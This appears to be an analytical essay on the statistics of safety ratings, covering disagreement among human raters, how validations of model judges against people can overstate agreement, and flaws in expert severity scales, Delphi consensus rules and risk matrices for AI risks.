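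The expert label differed from the raters' majority vote in 34% of conversations. In 30%, only the expert label was "unsafe", and in 4%, only the majority vote was. If we treat the majority vote as a single rater, the ratio of these two figures is 7.5, which implies about the same difference in strictness as between L and S. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about where "unsafe" begins, and less about which conversations are worse. The 66% agreement rate alone does not distinguish between these two kinds of disagreement.

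The majority vote also hides who disagreed. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Of 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters.

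According to Aroyo and colleagues, most annotation projects use only three to five raters per conversation. If a project picked five of these 104 people at random, a majority would call the reply unsafe 66% of the time. The figure would be 86% with five of the Black raters and 23% with five of the White raters. The label would depend heavily on which raters the project recruited, but someone who saw only the label would have no reason to suspect this.

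Homan and colleagues chose that conversation to illustrate the problem, and most differences between groups are smaller. They fitted a statistical model to ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 people and found no clear effect of race alone once they held other characteristics constant. Combinations of characteristics mattered more. For instance, South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call a conversation safe, while East Asian women were less likely to call one unsafe.

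Differences between groups were also modest in a study of images. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to rate 1,000 AI-generated images, shown with their prompts, on a five-level scale of harmfulness. A woman's rating was higher than a man's with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters and 0.503 for the youngest compared with the oldest. When raters were asked how harmful *other people* would find the image, the first two probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53.

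The overall reliability of these ratings was only 0.24, partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen images that divided trained raters. Reliability was not much better within groups, ranging from 0.21 among East Asian men to 0.29 among White women (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025, *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI*). Most of the disagreement was therefore between people of the same gender and ethnicity, so a developer who reports separate averages for each group will still miss most of it.

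### Does a higher score mean a more severe case?

Groups can also differ in what their scores mean. Mishra and colleagues used the image ratings to test whether a higher score from a group really indicated a more severe case. As a reference, they used labels of "safe" or "unsafe" from five trained raters who followed written guidelines. They took each group's most common score for an image, from 0 to 4, and calculated how often the trained raters had called images with that score unsafe. Two invented groups show what to look for:

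| Group's score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled unsafe, first group | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Labelled unsafe, second group | 10% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 90% |

In the second group, images scored 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely to be unsafe, so the group is effectively using three levels. Mishra and colleagues measure this pattern with monotonic precision area, which compares the share of images that are unsafe at each score with the shares at lower scores. It reaches 1 if the trained raters call none of the low-scored images unsafe and all of the high-scored ones unsafe. The first group would get 0.67 and the second 0.53.

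East Asian raters came closest to the second pattern, since the share of unsafe images did not rise consistently between their scores of 1 and 3. They were still about as good as other groups at separating clearly unsafe images from clearly safe ones. Averaging their scores with everyone else's would treat a 3 from them as worse than a 1, although the trained raters' labels give little support for that.

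No group was consistently the least responsive. For sexual images, Latinx raters had the lowest value, 0.34, compared with 0.45 for White raters. For violent images, they ranked second among the five ethnic groups, and for biased images, they and Black raters were the most responsive. A low value may reflect a group's own consistent view of severity, which differs from the one set of guidelines behind the reference labels, rather than careless rating.

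The method also detects a problem that rank correlations can miss. Mishra and colleagues simulated raters who gave mild cases a 0 and severe cases a random score above 0. These raters' rank correlation with true severity was almost the same as that of normal raters, because severe cases still scored higher than mild ones. Monotonic precision area dropped sharply, because a 4 no longer indicated a worse case than a 1. Such scoring could be a serious failure for a safety team that reviews only the highest scores.

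### Asking raters for more than one level

All these analyses use ratings in which each person had to choose one level, even if two seemed equally reasonable. This can distort agreement figures. Several other methods collect more information, and they suit different problems.

A study can let raters tick every level they would defend. Suppose one rater ticks 2 and 3 and another ticks 3 and 4. If each had to choose one level, they might choose 2 and 4 and appear to disagree by two levels, although both would accept a 3. This method works well when level descriptions overlap, as they did for the psychiatrists' question about boundaries, but it makes chance agreement more likely. On a five-level scale, two people who each tick two neighbouring levels at random will share at least one level 62.5% of the time, compared with 20% for two people who each pick one level at random. A study that uses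 this method should report how many levels raters ticked and how much overlap to expect by chance.

Raters can give a range, from the lowest to the highest plausible value for the underlying quantity. Two assessors who mean 2% and 30% by "high" would then give visibly different answers. Ranges also help to distinguish an unsure rater from a confident one. They need a quantity that people can put numbers on, such as the probability of an injury within a year, so they would be less useful for hatefulness or empathy. Some raters may give ranges that are too narrow, and checking this requires cases with known outcomes.

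Raters can label everything on the coarse scale and then rate a random sample again on a finer one. This takes much less work than using the finer scale throughout, and it directly measures how much disagreement the coarse labels hide.

That amount can be large. In the earlier normal model, the two raters' estimates correlate at 0.6 and typically differ by 0.89 standard deviations across all cases. If each rater calls the upper half of cases "high", their estimates still typically differ by 0.71 standard deviations among the cases that both call "high", which is only a fifth less.

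The sample must include cases on which the raters agreed. Many projects review only disagreements, so they miss differences between raters who chose the same level. It also helps to hide raters' earlier labels from them, since they might otherwise choose numbers to match. If the finer ratings are only noise, the coarse scale has lost little information.

For most large projects, the finer sample seems the best place to start, because it leaves the main rating task unchanged. Ticking several levels is better when raters complain that none of the descriptions fits, and ranges are better when the decision depends on a number.

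None of these methods explains why raters hold different views. To find out, Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start and publishing the ratings by approach. They also suggest sending the cases that divide experts most to a human reviewer, or having the system respond more cautiously to them. That could work well for the suicide and self-harm replies, but it relies on the scale to reveal the disagreement, so two experts who both choose 3 for different reasons would never trigger a review.

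## Checking a model's ratings against human ratings

A model judge can rate replies far faster and more cheaply than people can, but a developer first has to show that its ratings can replace human ones. In the usual check, people rate a sample of cases, the researcher reduces their ratings to one answer per case, the model rates the same cases, and the researcher reports how well the two sets of answers match. At every step, ordinary choices can raise the reported agreement without improving the model.

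### Choosing the people and the cases

Screening the raters usually makes them agree more. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 language models as judges of whether an answer matched a reference answer. Three experts scored the same 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1. The experts first studied worked examples and had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot of 350 tasks. Their average kappa with each other was 0.801. Screening makes sense for factual accuracy, where most answers are clearly right or wrong. When raters judge something like how harmful a reply is, screening could also remove people with a defensible but different view.

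A model's agreement with one group of people may not extend to others. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) studied stories that 23 language models wrote in ten languages. They found 1,580 associations between characters' traits, such as one between high income and being Jewish. They then asked 247 people in the United Kingdom, and the models themselves, whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype. The rank correlation between people's and models' ratings was 0.62. However, some associations, such as one between living in the countryside and being illiterate, appeared almost only in languages tied to developing countries. Because all the human raters were in the United Kingdom, the correlation does not show how far the models agree with the people such a stereotype describes.

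The choice of cases matters too, because correlations rise when the cases differ more. Suppose that a judge's scores correlate with people's at $r$ across all cases, and that the judge's scores in the chosen sample have a standard deviation $u$ times as large as they do overall. If the scores are normally distributed to begin with, the correlation in the sample is

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2 - 1)}}$$

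If a researcher keeps only the quarter of cases the judge scored lowest and the quarter it scored highest, $u$ is 1.36. A correlation of 0.40 then rises to 0.51, although the judge's scores have not changed.

Researchers often have good reasons to control the range of scores in a sample. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected 2,500 replies from 25 models. Three model judges rated every reply on five qualities, including caution and wordiness, and 151 people rated 300 of the replies. Contreras chose those 300 partly by splitting the replies into low, middle and high thirds by judge score, to cover the whole range. If the thirds are equal in size and equally represented, this barely widens the spread of scores. Taking equal numbers from each level of the scale would widen it much more whenever most replies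 score alike. Both designs are legitimate, but the resulting correlation applies to everyday replies only if the sample resembles them or the researcher reweights the sample.

### When more than one answer is reasonable

In most validations, each human rater gives one answer. This works well if only one answer is reasonable, but many rating questions have two. A sarcastic remark, for example, may be toxic under one reading of a definition and harmless under another. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish between a forced choice, in which a rater must pick one answer, and a response set, which contains every answer the rater considers reasonable.

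Suppose that people and two models answer the question "Is this reply toxic?" For the models, the percentages come from running each one many times:

| | Only "yes" is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | "Yes" as a forced choice | "Yes" in the response set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 30% | 55% | 70% |
| Model A | 40% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Model B | 55% | 45% | 0% | 55% | 55% |

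People who accept both answers split evenly when they have to choose, so 55% of people answer "yes". Model A's response sets match people's exactly, but it always picks "no" when it accepts both answers. Model B never accepts both, yet its forced choices match people's. Model B therefore scores higher in a standard validation, which compares forced choices.

Suppose the developer wants to remove any reply that at least 60% of people could reasonably call toxic. Based on people's response sets, the figure for this reply is 70%, so it should be removed. Model A would remove it, but Model B, which ranked higher in the standard validation, would wrongly keep it.

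If 55% of raters answer "yes", the share who would *accept* "yes" could be anything from 55% to 100%, depending on how many of those who answered "no" would also have accepted it. Asking more people the same question does not narrow this range. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can recover response sets from forced choices only if the task tells raters what to do when several answers seem right. For a yes-or-no question, it is enough to add a "maybe" option for raters to choose when both answers seem right.

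The paper compared nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, which covered qualities such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Judges chosen by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by comparing response sets. In an August 2025 version of the paper, which covered eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best forced-choice agreement with people on toxicity, and Mistral Small ranked second to last. But Claude's decisions about which texts to remove were 30% less consistent with people's decisions than Mistral Small's were.

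The 31% is a worst case and depends on a simulation. The researchers collected response sets from the models, but for people they had only forced choices from existing datasets. They therefore simulated different probabilities that someone who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. In the example above, this probability is one in three, because 15 of the 45% who answered "no" would also have accepted "yes". The best forced-choice statistic did nearly as well as response sets until the probability reached about 0.2 to 0.3. The models' own values ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 on a question about how fluent a summary was, so high values are plausible for people too. But the simulation used one value for every case in a task, while people probably accept both answers more often in ambiguous cases than in clear ones.

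Researchers need not collect response sets for every case. Guerdan and colleagues simulated having both forced choices and response sets for only 100 cases, and used these to adjust the forced choices for the rest. They chose judges almost as good as those chosen with complete response sets.

### Cutting or condensing the ratings

Researchers can also simplify ratings after people have given them. *MHSafeEval* counted any harm score above 1 as harmful and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge agreed with people in 77.9 to 86.8% of cases, which the paper describes as strong agreement, although every kappa was below 0.4.

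A judge that gave every conversation the more common label would have matched the human ratings about as often as GPT-4o-mini did. If GPT-4o-mini and the people used that label equally often, the kappas imply that such a judge would have matched people on 76 to 79% of conversations where GPT-4o-mini's exact agreement was 77.9%, and on 88 or 89% where it was 86.8%. The kappas also show that GPT-4o-mini was better than such a judge at telling harmful from harmless conversations, but not by much.

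The conversations that most divided the human annotators help explain why. In all of them, the counsellor went along with a harmful idea instead of introducing it. In a level 2 example, a client plays down the danger of an overdose, and the counsellor asks what makes the client feel that way. In a level 4 example, a client prefers herbal supplements to prescribed antidepressants, and the counsellor replies that some people do. *MHSafeEval* presents the low agreement as evidence that even trained clinicians may overlook such harms. The disagreement may also mean that both "harmful" and "harmless" were reasonable answers. Asking why a client believes something can be a sensible way to begin, and whether it is harmful depends partly on what the counsellor does next.

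Le Jeune and colleagues took the median of about eight people's ratings for each association, and the median of three ratings from each model, before calculating their correlation of 0.62. Medians reduce the influence of careless ratings, but they hide disagreement. If half the raters give an association a 2 and the other half give it a 4, the median is 3. A model that rates it 3 then matches the human label exactly, even though no person gave that rating.

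### What averaging does to agreement

Averages usually agree better than individual ratings, because each rater's errors partly cancel out. Suppose that every rating consists of a view of the case that all raters share and an independent error, and that any two raters' scores correlate at $r$. If the models are exactly as good as the people, the average of $m$ models' scores correlates with the average of $n$ people's scores at

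$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{\left(r + \frac{1-r}{m}\right)\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)}}$$

With $r$ at 0.50, a researcher who had six models and 12 people could report any of these figures:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One model with one person | 0.50 |
| One model with the average of 12 people | 0.68 |
| The average of six models with the average of 12 people | 0.89 |

In this example the model is exactly as good as a human rater, but a researcher who compares 0.68 with the 0.50 between two people might conclude that it is better.

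In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items. On a scale from 0 to 5, the intraclass correlation (ICC) between the students' average and the models' average was 0.853. Individual models agreed less closely with the students' average, with ICCs ranging from 0.596 for a small Mistral model to 0.816 for GPT-4o. The students' average had a reliability of 0.957, but this implies an ICC of only about 0.65 between two individual students.

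The gap was wider for open-ended questions. The average of the six models had a reliability of 0.632 on items from MT-Bench, a set of such questions. That implies an ICC of only 0.22 between two individual models. A developer who plans to use one model should not rely on figures for the average of six.

Averaging over cases has a similar effect. If a person's and a judge's scores for single replies correlate at 0.20, and they agree only about which model is better overall, then averaging 20 replies per model raises the correlation to 0.83. That figure is appropriate for ranking models but not for deciding which individual replies to block, because the judge would still be unreliable on each reply.

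Contreras reports modest agreement among the human raters on single replies, with ICCs from 0.18 to 0.43 across the five qualities. Each model's average, which usually combined about 37 human ratings, was more reliable, at 0.31 to 0.62. The judges' averages correlated with the human raters' averages at 0.25 for deference and 0.63 for caution, with a mean of 0.51 across the qualities. These correlations are imprecise because each compares only 25 pairs of averages, however many replies went into them. The 95% interval for caution runs from 0.18 to 0.84.

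Noise in the human ratings can also make a judge look biased. The judges' averages for wordiness correlated at 0.87 with the number of words a model wrote, compared with 0.44 for people's averages. Contreras sees this as a sign that judges rely on length. But the human averages had a reliability of only 0.31. The standard correction for such noise divides 0.44 by the square root of 0.31, which gives 0.79. Most of the gap between people and judges may therefore come from having few human ratings per model.

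Averaging does not remove errors that judges share. Contreras also had the 25 models describe their own behaviour in a questionnaire. On responsiveness, a broad measure of how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request, these self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's (0.26 after correcting for noise). A researcher who tested the questionnaire against model judges alone would have thought it worked, even though the judges' ratings correlated with people's at 0.59. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04) and needs replication, but it shows why agreement with a validated judge cannot replace direct comparison with people.

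### Changing the range of the scale

Li and colleagues had everyone score every item three times, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The table gives the ICC between the students' average and the models' average. The last column shows the average gap between the two on the 0–5 scale, as a share of the scale's length:

| Benchmark | What it covers | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
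| STS-B | Similarity of sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 | 10.2% |
| MoralChoice | Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 | 9.5% |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 | 13.0% |
| SummEval | Quality of summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 | 10.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 | 15.7% |
| MT-Bench | Open-ended answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 | 8.5% |
| All items | | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 | 11.1% |

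Raters could use fractions on every scale, so a score of 3.7 out of 5 carried as much detail as 74 out of 100. The experiment therefore tested the range of numbers, not the number of levels, and the bottom row doesn't show whether six whole-number levels would work better than 11 or 101.

The advantage of the 0–5 scale is also small and not entirely stable. Li and colleagues reran Llama and Gemini at different settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Gemini's ICC on the 0–100 scale ranged from 0.704 to 0.784, a larger spread than the difference between any two scales in the bottom row. The 0–5 scale had the highest ICC in five of the eight combinations of model and temperature and tied for highest in another. This is some evidence for it, but a designer shouldn't expect much from changing the range alone.

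The choice of benchmark mattered far more. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC ranged from 0.517 to 0.905 across benchmarks, and the pooled figure of 0.853 does not represent any of the three difficult ones. Pooling can raise an ICC because it includes differences between benchmarks. If people and models both score moral choices lower than summaries, that counts as agreement even if they disagree about which summary is better.

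MT-Bench has the lowest ICC in its column but also the smallest average gap. This is possible if most answers received similar scores, because an ICC falls when the cases differ little. A researcher could truthfully report either that the models were within 8.5% of the students on average or that the ICC was 0.517, but the two would give readers very different impressions. Reporting both figures for each benchmark avoids this.

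### Separating presence from severity

A harm score often combines two judgements, whether a problem is present and how serious it is. Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, had three model judges separate the two. They looked for six kinds of risky language in six small models' answers to 200 patients' questions, and scored the severity of each from 0 to 5. The rubric described levels 1, 3 and 5 for each kind. For example, telling a patient to stop taking insulin was a 5.

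For doses, alpha was 0.702 for presence and 0.708 for severity. The corresponding figures were 0.644 and 0.659 for advice about urgency, and 0.620 and 0.624 for advice about medicines that a patient should not combine. These alphas measure agreement among the three judges, not agreement with human raters, so they cannot reveal errors that all three judges make.

Even a separate alpha for severity can mostly reflect agreement about presence. Suppose that 20% of answers mention a dose, and that two judges always recognise which ones do and score the rest 0. If each judge then picked a severity from 1 to 5 at random for every answer with a dose, alpha for severity would still be 0.78 with squared distances, because the judges would agree on all the zeros.

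Doshi's judges were probably not guessing, since their alphas were slightly higher for severity than for presence. But the same pattern would appear if the judges gave nearly every risky answer the same severity. Calculating a second alpha for only the answers that all the judges flagged would show whether they could tell serious cases from mild ones.

Alpha was only 0.19 for overconfident claims and 0.31 for mentions of high-risk medicines, the two kinds that required clinical judgement. The study's main finding depends on these ratings. Two of the three medically trained models made more overconfident claims than their general counterparts and mentioned high-risk medicines less. Random disagreement between judges would tend to make such differences harder to detect, but one judge's unusual reaction to a medical style of writing could create them. People should therefore check this result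 before anyone relies on it.

Models may also use less of a severity scale than people do, as Le Jeune and colleagues found when models rated stereotypes. The rank correlation can still be high. Suppose that people give each of five levels to a fifth of the associations, and that a model gives 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 to those that people rate 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The rank correlation is 0.95. Le Jeune and colleagues count an association as harmful if its median human rating is at least 4, so people would call 40% of these associations harmful and the model only 20%. Adding a point to every score would correct a model that was always one point too lenient, but here it would raise the model's share to 60%, because the model gives the same score to associations that people rate 3 and 4.

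### A validation that tests the intended use

A better validation starts by comparing the model with each person separately, and then people with each other. Han and colleagues first compared 54 models with the experts' average score, and 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80. Only 27 of those 36 also had kappas with individual experts that were close to, or higher than, the experts' kappas with each other. To explain the difference, they describe a hypothetical judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low. It could have a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of only 0.45.

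Four models agreed with individual experts more closely than the experts agreed with each other. This can happen when a model makes fewer random errors than a person does. Han and colleagues note that it may also mean the model oversimplifies difficult cases, and kappa can't distinguish between these explanations.

Their pass mark is less convincing. A model counts as human-like if its kappa is within one standard deviation of the average between experts, but with three experts, that standard deviation comes from only three pairs. A very good model can fail if the three kappas happen to be close together, and a poor model can pass if one expert is an outlier. A margin fixed in advance would be easier to defend, for instance a kappa no more than 0.05 below the human average, with a confidence interval for the difference.

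Human agreement is also a poor standard when people barely agree. The psychiatrists who rated chatbots' professional boundaries had an alpha below zero, so almost any model could match their level of agreement. In such cases, it is useful to clarify the question before testing a model on it.

The next step is to keep the whole distribution of ratings for each case. One way to compare distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which was the forced-choice statistic that usually worked best for Guerdan and colleagues:

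$$D = \sum_k h_k \log \frac{h_k}{j_k}$$

Here $h_k$ is the share of people who chose level $k$, and $j_k$ is the share of the judge's runs that gave that level. A value of zero means the distributions are identical. Suppose 55% of people call a reply toxic. One judge calls it toxic in 60% of runs and another in 99%. Both match the majority, so they score the same on exact agreement. Their divergences are 0.005 and 1.39. The second is much larger because that judge almost never gives the answer that 45% of people chose.

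The statistic ignores the order of the severity levels, so it penalizes confusing 2 with 3 as much as confusing 2 with 5. It also becomes infinite if people used a level that never appeared in the judge's runs, which is likely with only a few runs. A researcher can prevent this by adding a small amount to each level's share. The judge needs several runs because its scores can change from one run to the next, as Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette*. But this variation is not the same as human disagreement. If a judge calls a reply toxic in 55% of runs, the split may reflect uncertainty, even when it matches a split among people who are each certain of their answers.

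The last step is to test the decision the ratings will support. For filtering, Guerdan and colleagues count how often the judge and people would agree on whether to keep or remove a text. For estimating how common a harm is, they subtract the share of texts that people would flag from the share the judge would flag.

A judge can estimate correctly how common a harm is and still be useless as a filter. If people and the judge each flag 10% of replies but never the same ones, the judge's estimate will be exactly right and it will agree with people on 80% of replies, but it will miss every reply that people flagged. When harms are rare, the developer should therefore also report how many harmful replies the judge missed and how many harmless ones it flagged.

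The test also has to use the kind of cases the judge will rate. These can change, as in *MHSafeEval*, where an attacking model revises a conversation up to five times and stops once the judge scores it 2 or higher. If the judge wrongly flagged 10% of harmless conversations, and its errors on different versions were independent, five harmless versions would have a 41% chance of producing a false alarm. The judge counted 53 to 87% of attacks as successful on the first attempt, depending on the model under attack, and 91 to 99.7% after the revisions. Much of that increase may be real, because the revisions were meant to draw out worse replies. To find out how much, human raters would have to score a random sample of the final conversations without seeing the judge's ratings.

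## Expert ratings of AI risks and risk matrices

When experts rate how much harm AI will cause by 2030, the harm hasn't happened yet, so researchers can't check the rating by asking more people to examine the harm, as they can with a rating of a chatbot's reply. Agreement among the experts is then often the main evidence for the rating.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks, from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see the group's anonymous answers between rounds. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

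Each expert rated severity by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for a future in which organisations and governments carry on as before, and once for a future with practical, cost-effective safety measures.

### Five levels for ten kinds of harm

The researchers described each level for ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy. The descriptions for two of them were:

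| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

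An expert who expects 100 deaths and one who expects a million could both put all their points on "severe", although their estimates differ 10,000-fold. For financial losses, "severe" covers only a 100-fold range. "Catastrophic" has no upper limit, so it includes both a disaster that kills two million people and human extinction.

The levels also imply inconsistent trade-offs between lives and money. At the top of "substantial", 99 deaths count the same as a loss of $100 million, or about $1 million per death. At the top of "severe", a million deaths count the same as $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. Two experts who expect the same events could therefore choose different levels if one thinks about deaths and the other about money. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the outcomes described at a given level may not be equally bad.

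No level on the scale covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. After a pilot, the researchers had raised the lower limit of "catastrophic" from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. One expert asked where to put losses in the gap.

The experts' written comments suggest that "catastrophic" meant very different things to them. One counted AI-assisted scams that cost over $20 billion a year, apparently spreading the $100 billion threshold over five years. Another calculated that a million software engineers losing $100,000 jobs for a year would qualify, even if society as a whole benefited from AI. A third described an AI system that creates a virus and kills humanity. If all three had given "catastrophic" a 20% chance, their ratings would have matched exactly, even though they had different outcomes in mind.

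This matters for the study's main result, that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if current practices continue. Saeri and colleagues compare this with forecasting tournaments that produced probabilities of 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030. But in one of those tournaments, "catastrophic" meant about 800 million deaths, so the figures are estimates of different things. The researchers add that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

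### What an average level hides

Dividing points among levels preserves information that a single choice would lose. Suppose two experts both give "substantial" 45%, but one gives "catastrophic" 1% and the other gives it 30%. If they had to choose the most likely level, both could choose "substantial". In the Delphi study, the experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. For failures of AI governance, one expert put it at 40%, while the panel's average was about 14%.

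The researchers also calculated a mean severity for each risk by multiplying each level's number by its probability and adding the results. This discards much of the information again. Dangerous capabilities (AI systems' ability to cause mass harm, for example through deception or weapons design) and competitive dynamics (races between developers or states) both had a mean severity of 3.49. Their probabilities of catastrophe were 21.5% and 16.6%. The next table shows how this can happen, using the published figures for "catastrophic" and invented figures for the other levels:

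| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.5% | 16% | 30% | 29% | 21.5% | 3.49 |
| Competitive dynamics | 2.8% | 13.6% | 32% | 35% | 16.6% | 3.49 |

The means are equal because the calculation treats every step between levels as the same size, although the steps differ greatly when measured in deaths. If "substantial" meant 10 deaths, "severe" 10,000 and "catastrophic" 10 million, the expected number of deaths would be about 2.15 million for dangerous capabilities and 1.66 million for competitive dynamics. Nearly all of both totals comes from the catastrophic level, so dangerous capabilities, which has the higher chance of catastrophe, would be 29% worse.

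The difference between 21.5% and 16.6% is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (16.9 to 26.4% and 12.0 to 21.6%) and different groups of people rated the two risks. These figures don't establish that dangerous capabilities are worse, but the identical means aren't evidence that the two risks are equally bad either.

Mean severity can also make a large change look small. With practical safety measures, the experts' average probability of catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 7% for competitive dynamics, roughly half the earlier figures or less. Yet mean severity fell by only 0.36 to 0.53 of a level for all 24 risks.

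The ranking also changed when all the experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was 20th by severity. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on 26.8% of experts' lists. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of lists. The experts were far from agreeing on a top three, even though weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top on both measures.

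### When experts count as agreeing

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups, such as AI users and AI developers, were to each risk. This time they chose a single level, from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable). Saeri and colleagues defined consensus on a pair of group and risk as at least 90% of the ratings being within one level of the median. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the pairs with a median of 5, but on only 14% of those rated "moderately vulnerable".

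Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable and disagree more about ratings in the middle of the scale. They think most of this disagreement is about facts, so better evidence could resolve it. MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the disagreement about moderate ratings for industries to uncertainty about how AI adoption will affect those industries.

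The scale itself probably contributes too. Suppose experts' views of vulnerability are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-offs between ratings are at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. If the average view is 3, the ratings within one level of the median are 2, 3 and 4, which cover views from 1.5 to 4.5. About 87% of experts fall in that range, so there is no consensus. If the average view is 5.2, every view above 3.5 counts as within one level of 5, however extreme it is. That includes 96% of experts, so there is a consensus, although their views vary just as much.

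A gap of nine percentage points may seem too small to matter, but it falls on either side of the 90% requirement. The paper also describes that requirement in three different ways. The results section gives only the 90% rule. The methods section adds that more than 60% of experts must choose the median itself, while the supplement puts this figure at more than 50%. The following table shows the largest standard deviation that each version would accept as consensus:

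| Version of the rule | Average view of 3 | Average view of 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% within one level of the median | 0.91 | 1.33 |
| The same, and over 50% on the median | 0.74 | 1.33 |
| The same, and over 60% on the median | 0.59 | 1.33 |

The additional requirement makes consensus much harder in the middle of the scale but no harder at this point near the top. If experts' views had a standard deviation of 1, 76% of experts would choose 5 when the average view was 5.2, but only 38% would choose 3 when the average was 3.

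The end of the scale is still unlikely to explain the whole difference between 81% and 14%. It gives no advantage when the average view is only just high enough for a median of 5. At an average of 4.6, for example, 86% of views fall within one level of the median, about the same as in the middle of the scale. If the standard deviation were 1 for every pair, about four-fifths of the pairs with a median of 5 would need an average view above roughly 4.8 to match the reported figure. No "moderately vulnerable" pair would then have reached consensus except by chance, but some did, so the experts must have disagreed more about some pairs than others.

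A median of 3 can also result from disagreement, because it may fall between two opposing groups of experts. This can't happen at the top of the scale, since a median of 5 normally requires at least half the experts to choose 5. Sorting the pairs by their medians therefore partly sorts them by agreement.

A fairer comparison would estimate the spread of experts' views separately for each pair. Suppose that 4.5% of experts choose 3 or lower and 24.2% choose 4 or lower. In a normal distribution, these shares correspond to points 1.7 and 0.7 standard deviations below the average. The two cut-offs, 3.5 and 4.5, are therefore one standard deviation apart, so the standard deviation is 1 and the average is 5.2. The same calculation works in the middle of the scale. It assumes equally spaced cut-offs that all experts share, but a pair no longer appears to show more agreement merely because its ratings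 are near the end of the scale.

The definition of vulnerability may also have caused some of the disagreement. It combined exposure to a risk with how badly the group would be harmed, just as the psychiatrists' question about chatbots' boundaries combined two things. One expert argued that users would suffer from attacks on AI systems but were not themselves exposed to them.

The experts also rated each group's responsibility for addressing each risk, using a definition that combined obligation, capability and causal influence. One expert rated regulators "minimally responsible" for AI-enabled fraud, comparing them to judges, who are not responsible for the crimes they try. Most of the panel rated regulators' responsibility much higher for nearly every risk. Saeri and colleagues think disagreements about responsibility are mainly about values, but some may be about what "responsible" means.

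Finally, the ratings were not independent. Between rounds, experts saw charts of everyone's answers and read each other's comments. One expert then changed their rating of the education sector's vulnerability to interacting AI agents from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable. Others kept unusual ratings and explained why. Keeping a rating was easy because each new questionnaire already contained the expert's previous answers. The final agreement may reflect learning, conformity or both. Comparing the September ratings with the November ones would show how much the feedback contributed.

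### How a risk matrix can rank risks wrongly

Many organisations combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix. An assessor chooses a level for each, and the matrix converts the pair into an overall rating. This simple version uses three of the Delphi study's severity levels:

| Chance within five years | Substantial (1–99 deaths) | Severe (100 to 1 million) | Catastrophic (over 1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
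| Over 50% | Medium | High | High |
| 10% to 50% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 10% | Low | Low | Medium |

In the matrix, a 60% chance of 200 deaths gets a "high" rating, while an 8% chance of 500,000 deaths gets a "low" one. The expected number of deaths is 120 in the first case and 40,000 in the second, which is over 300 times as many.

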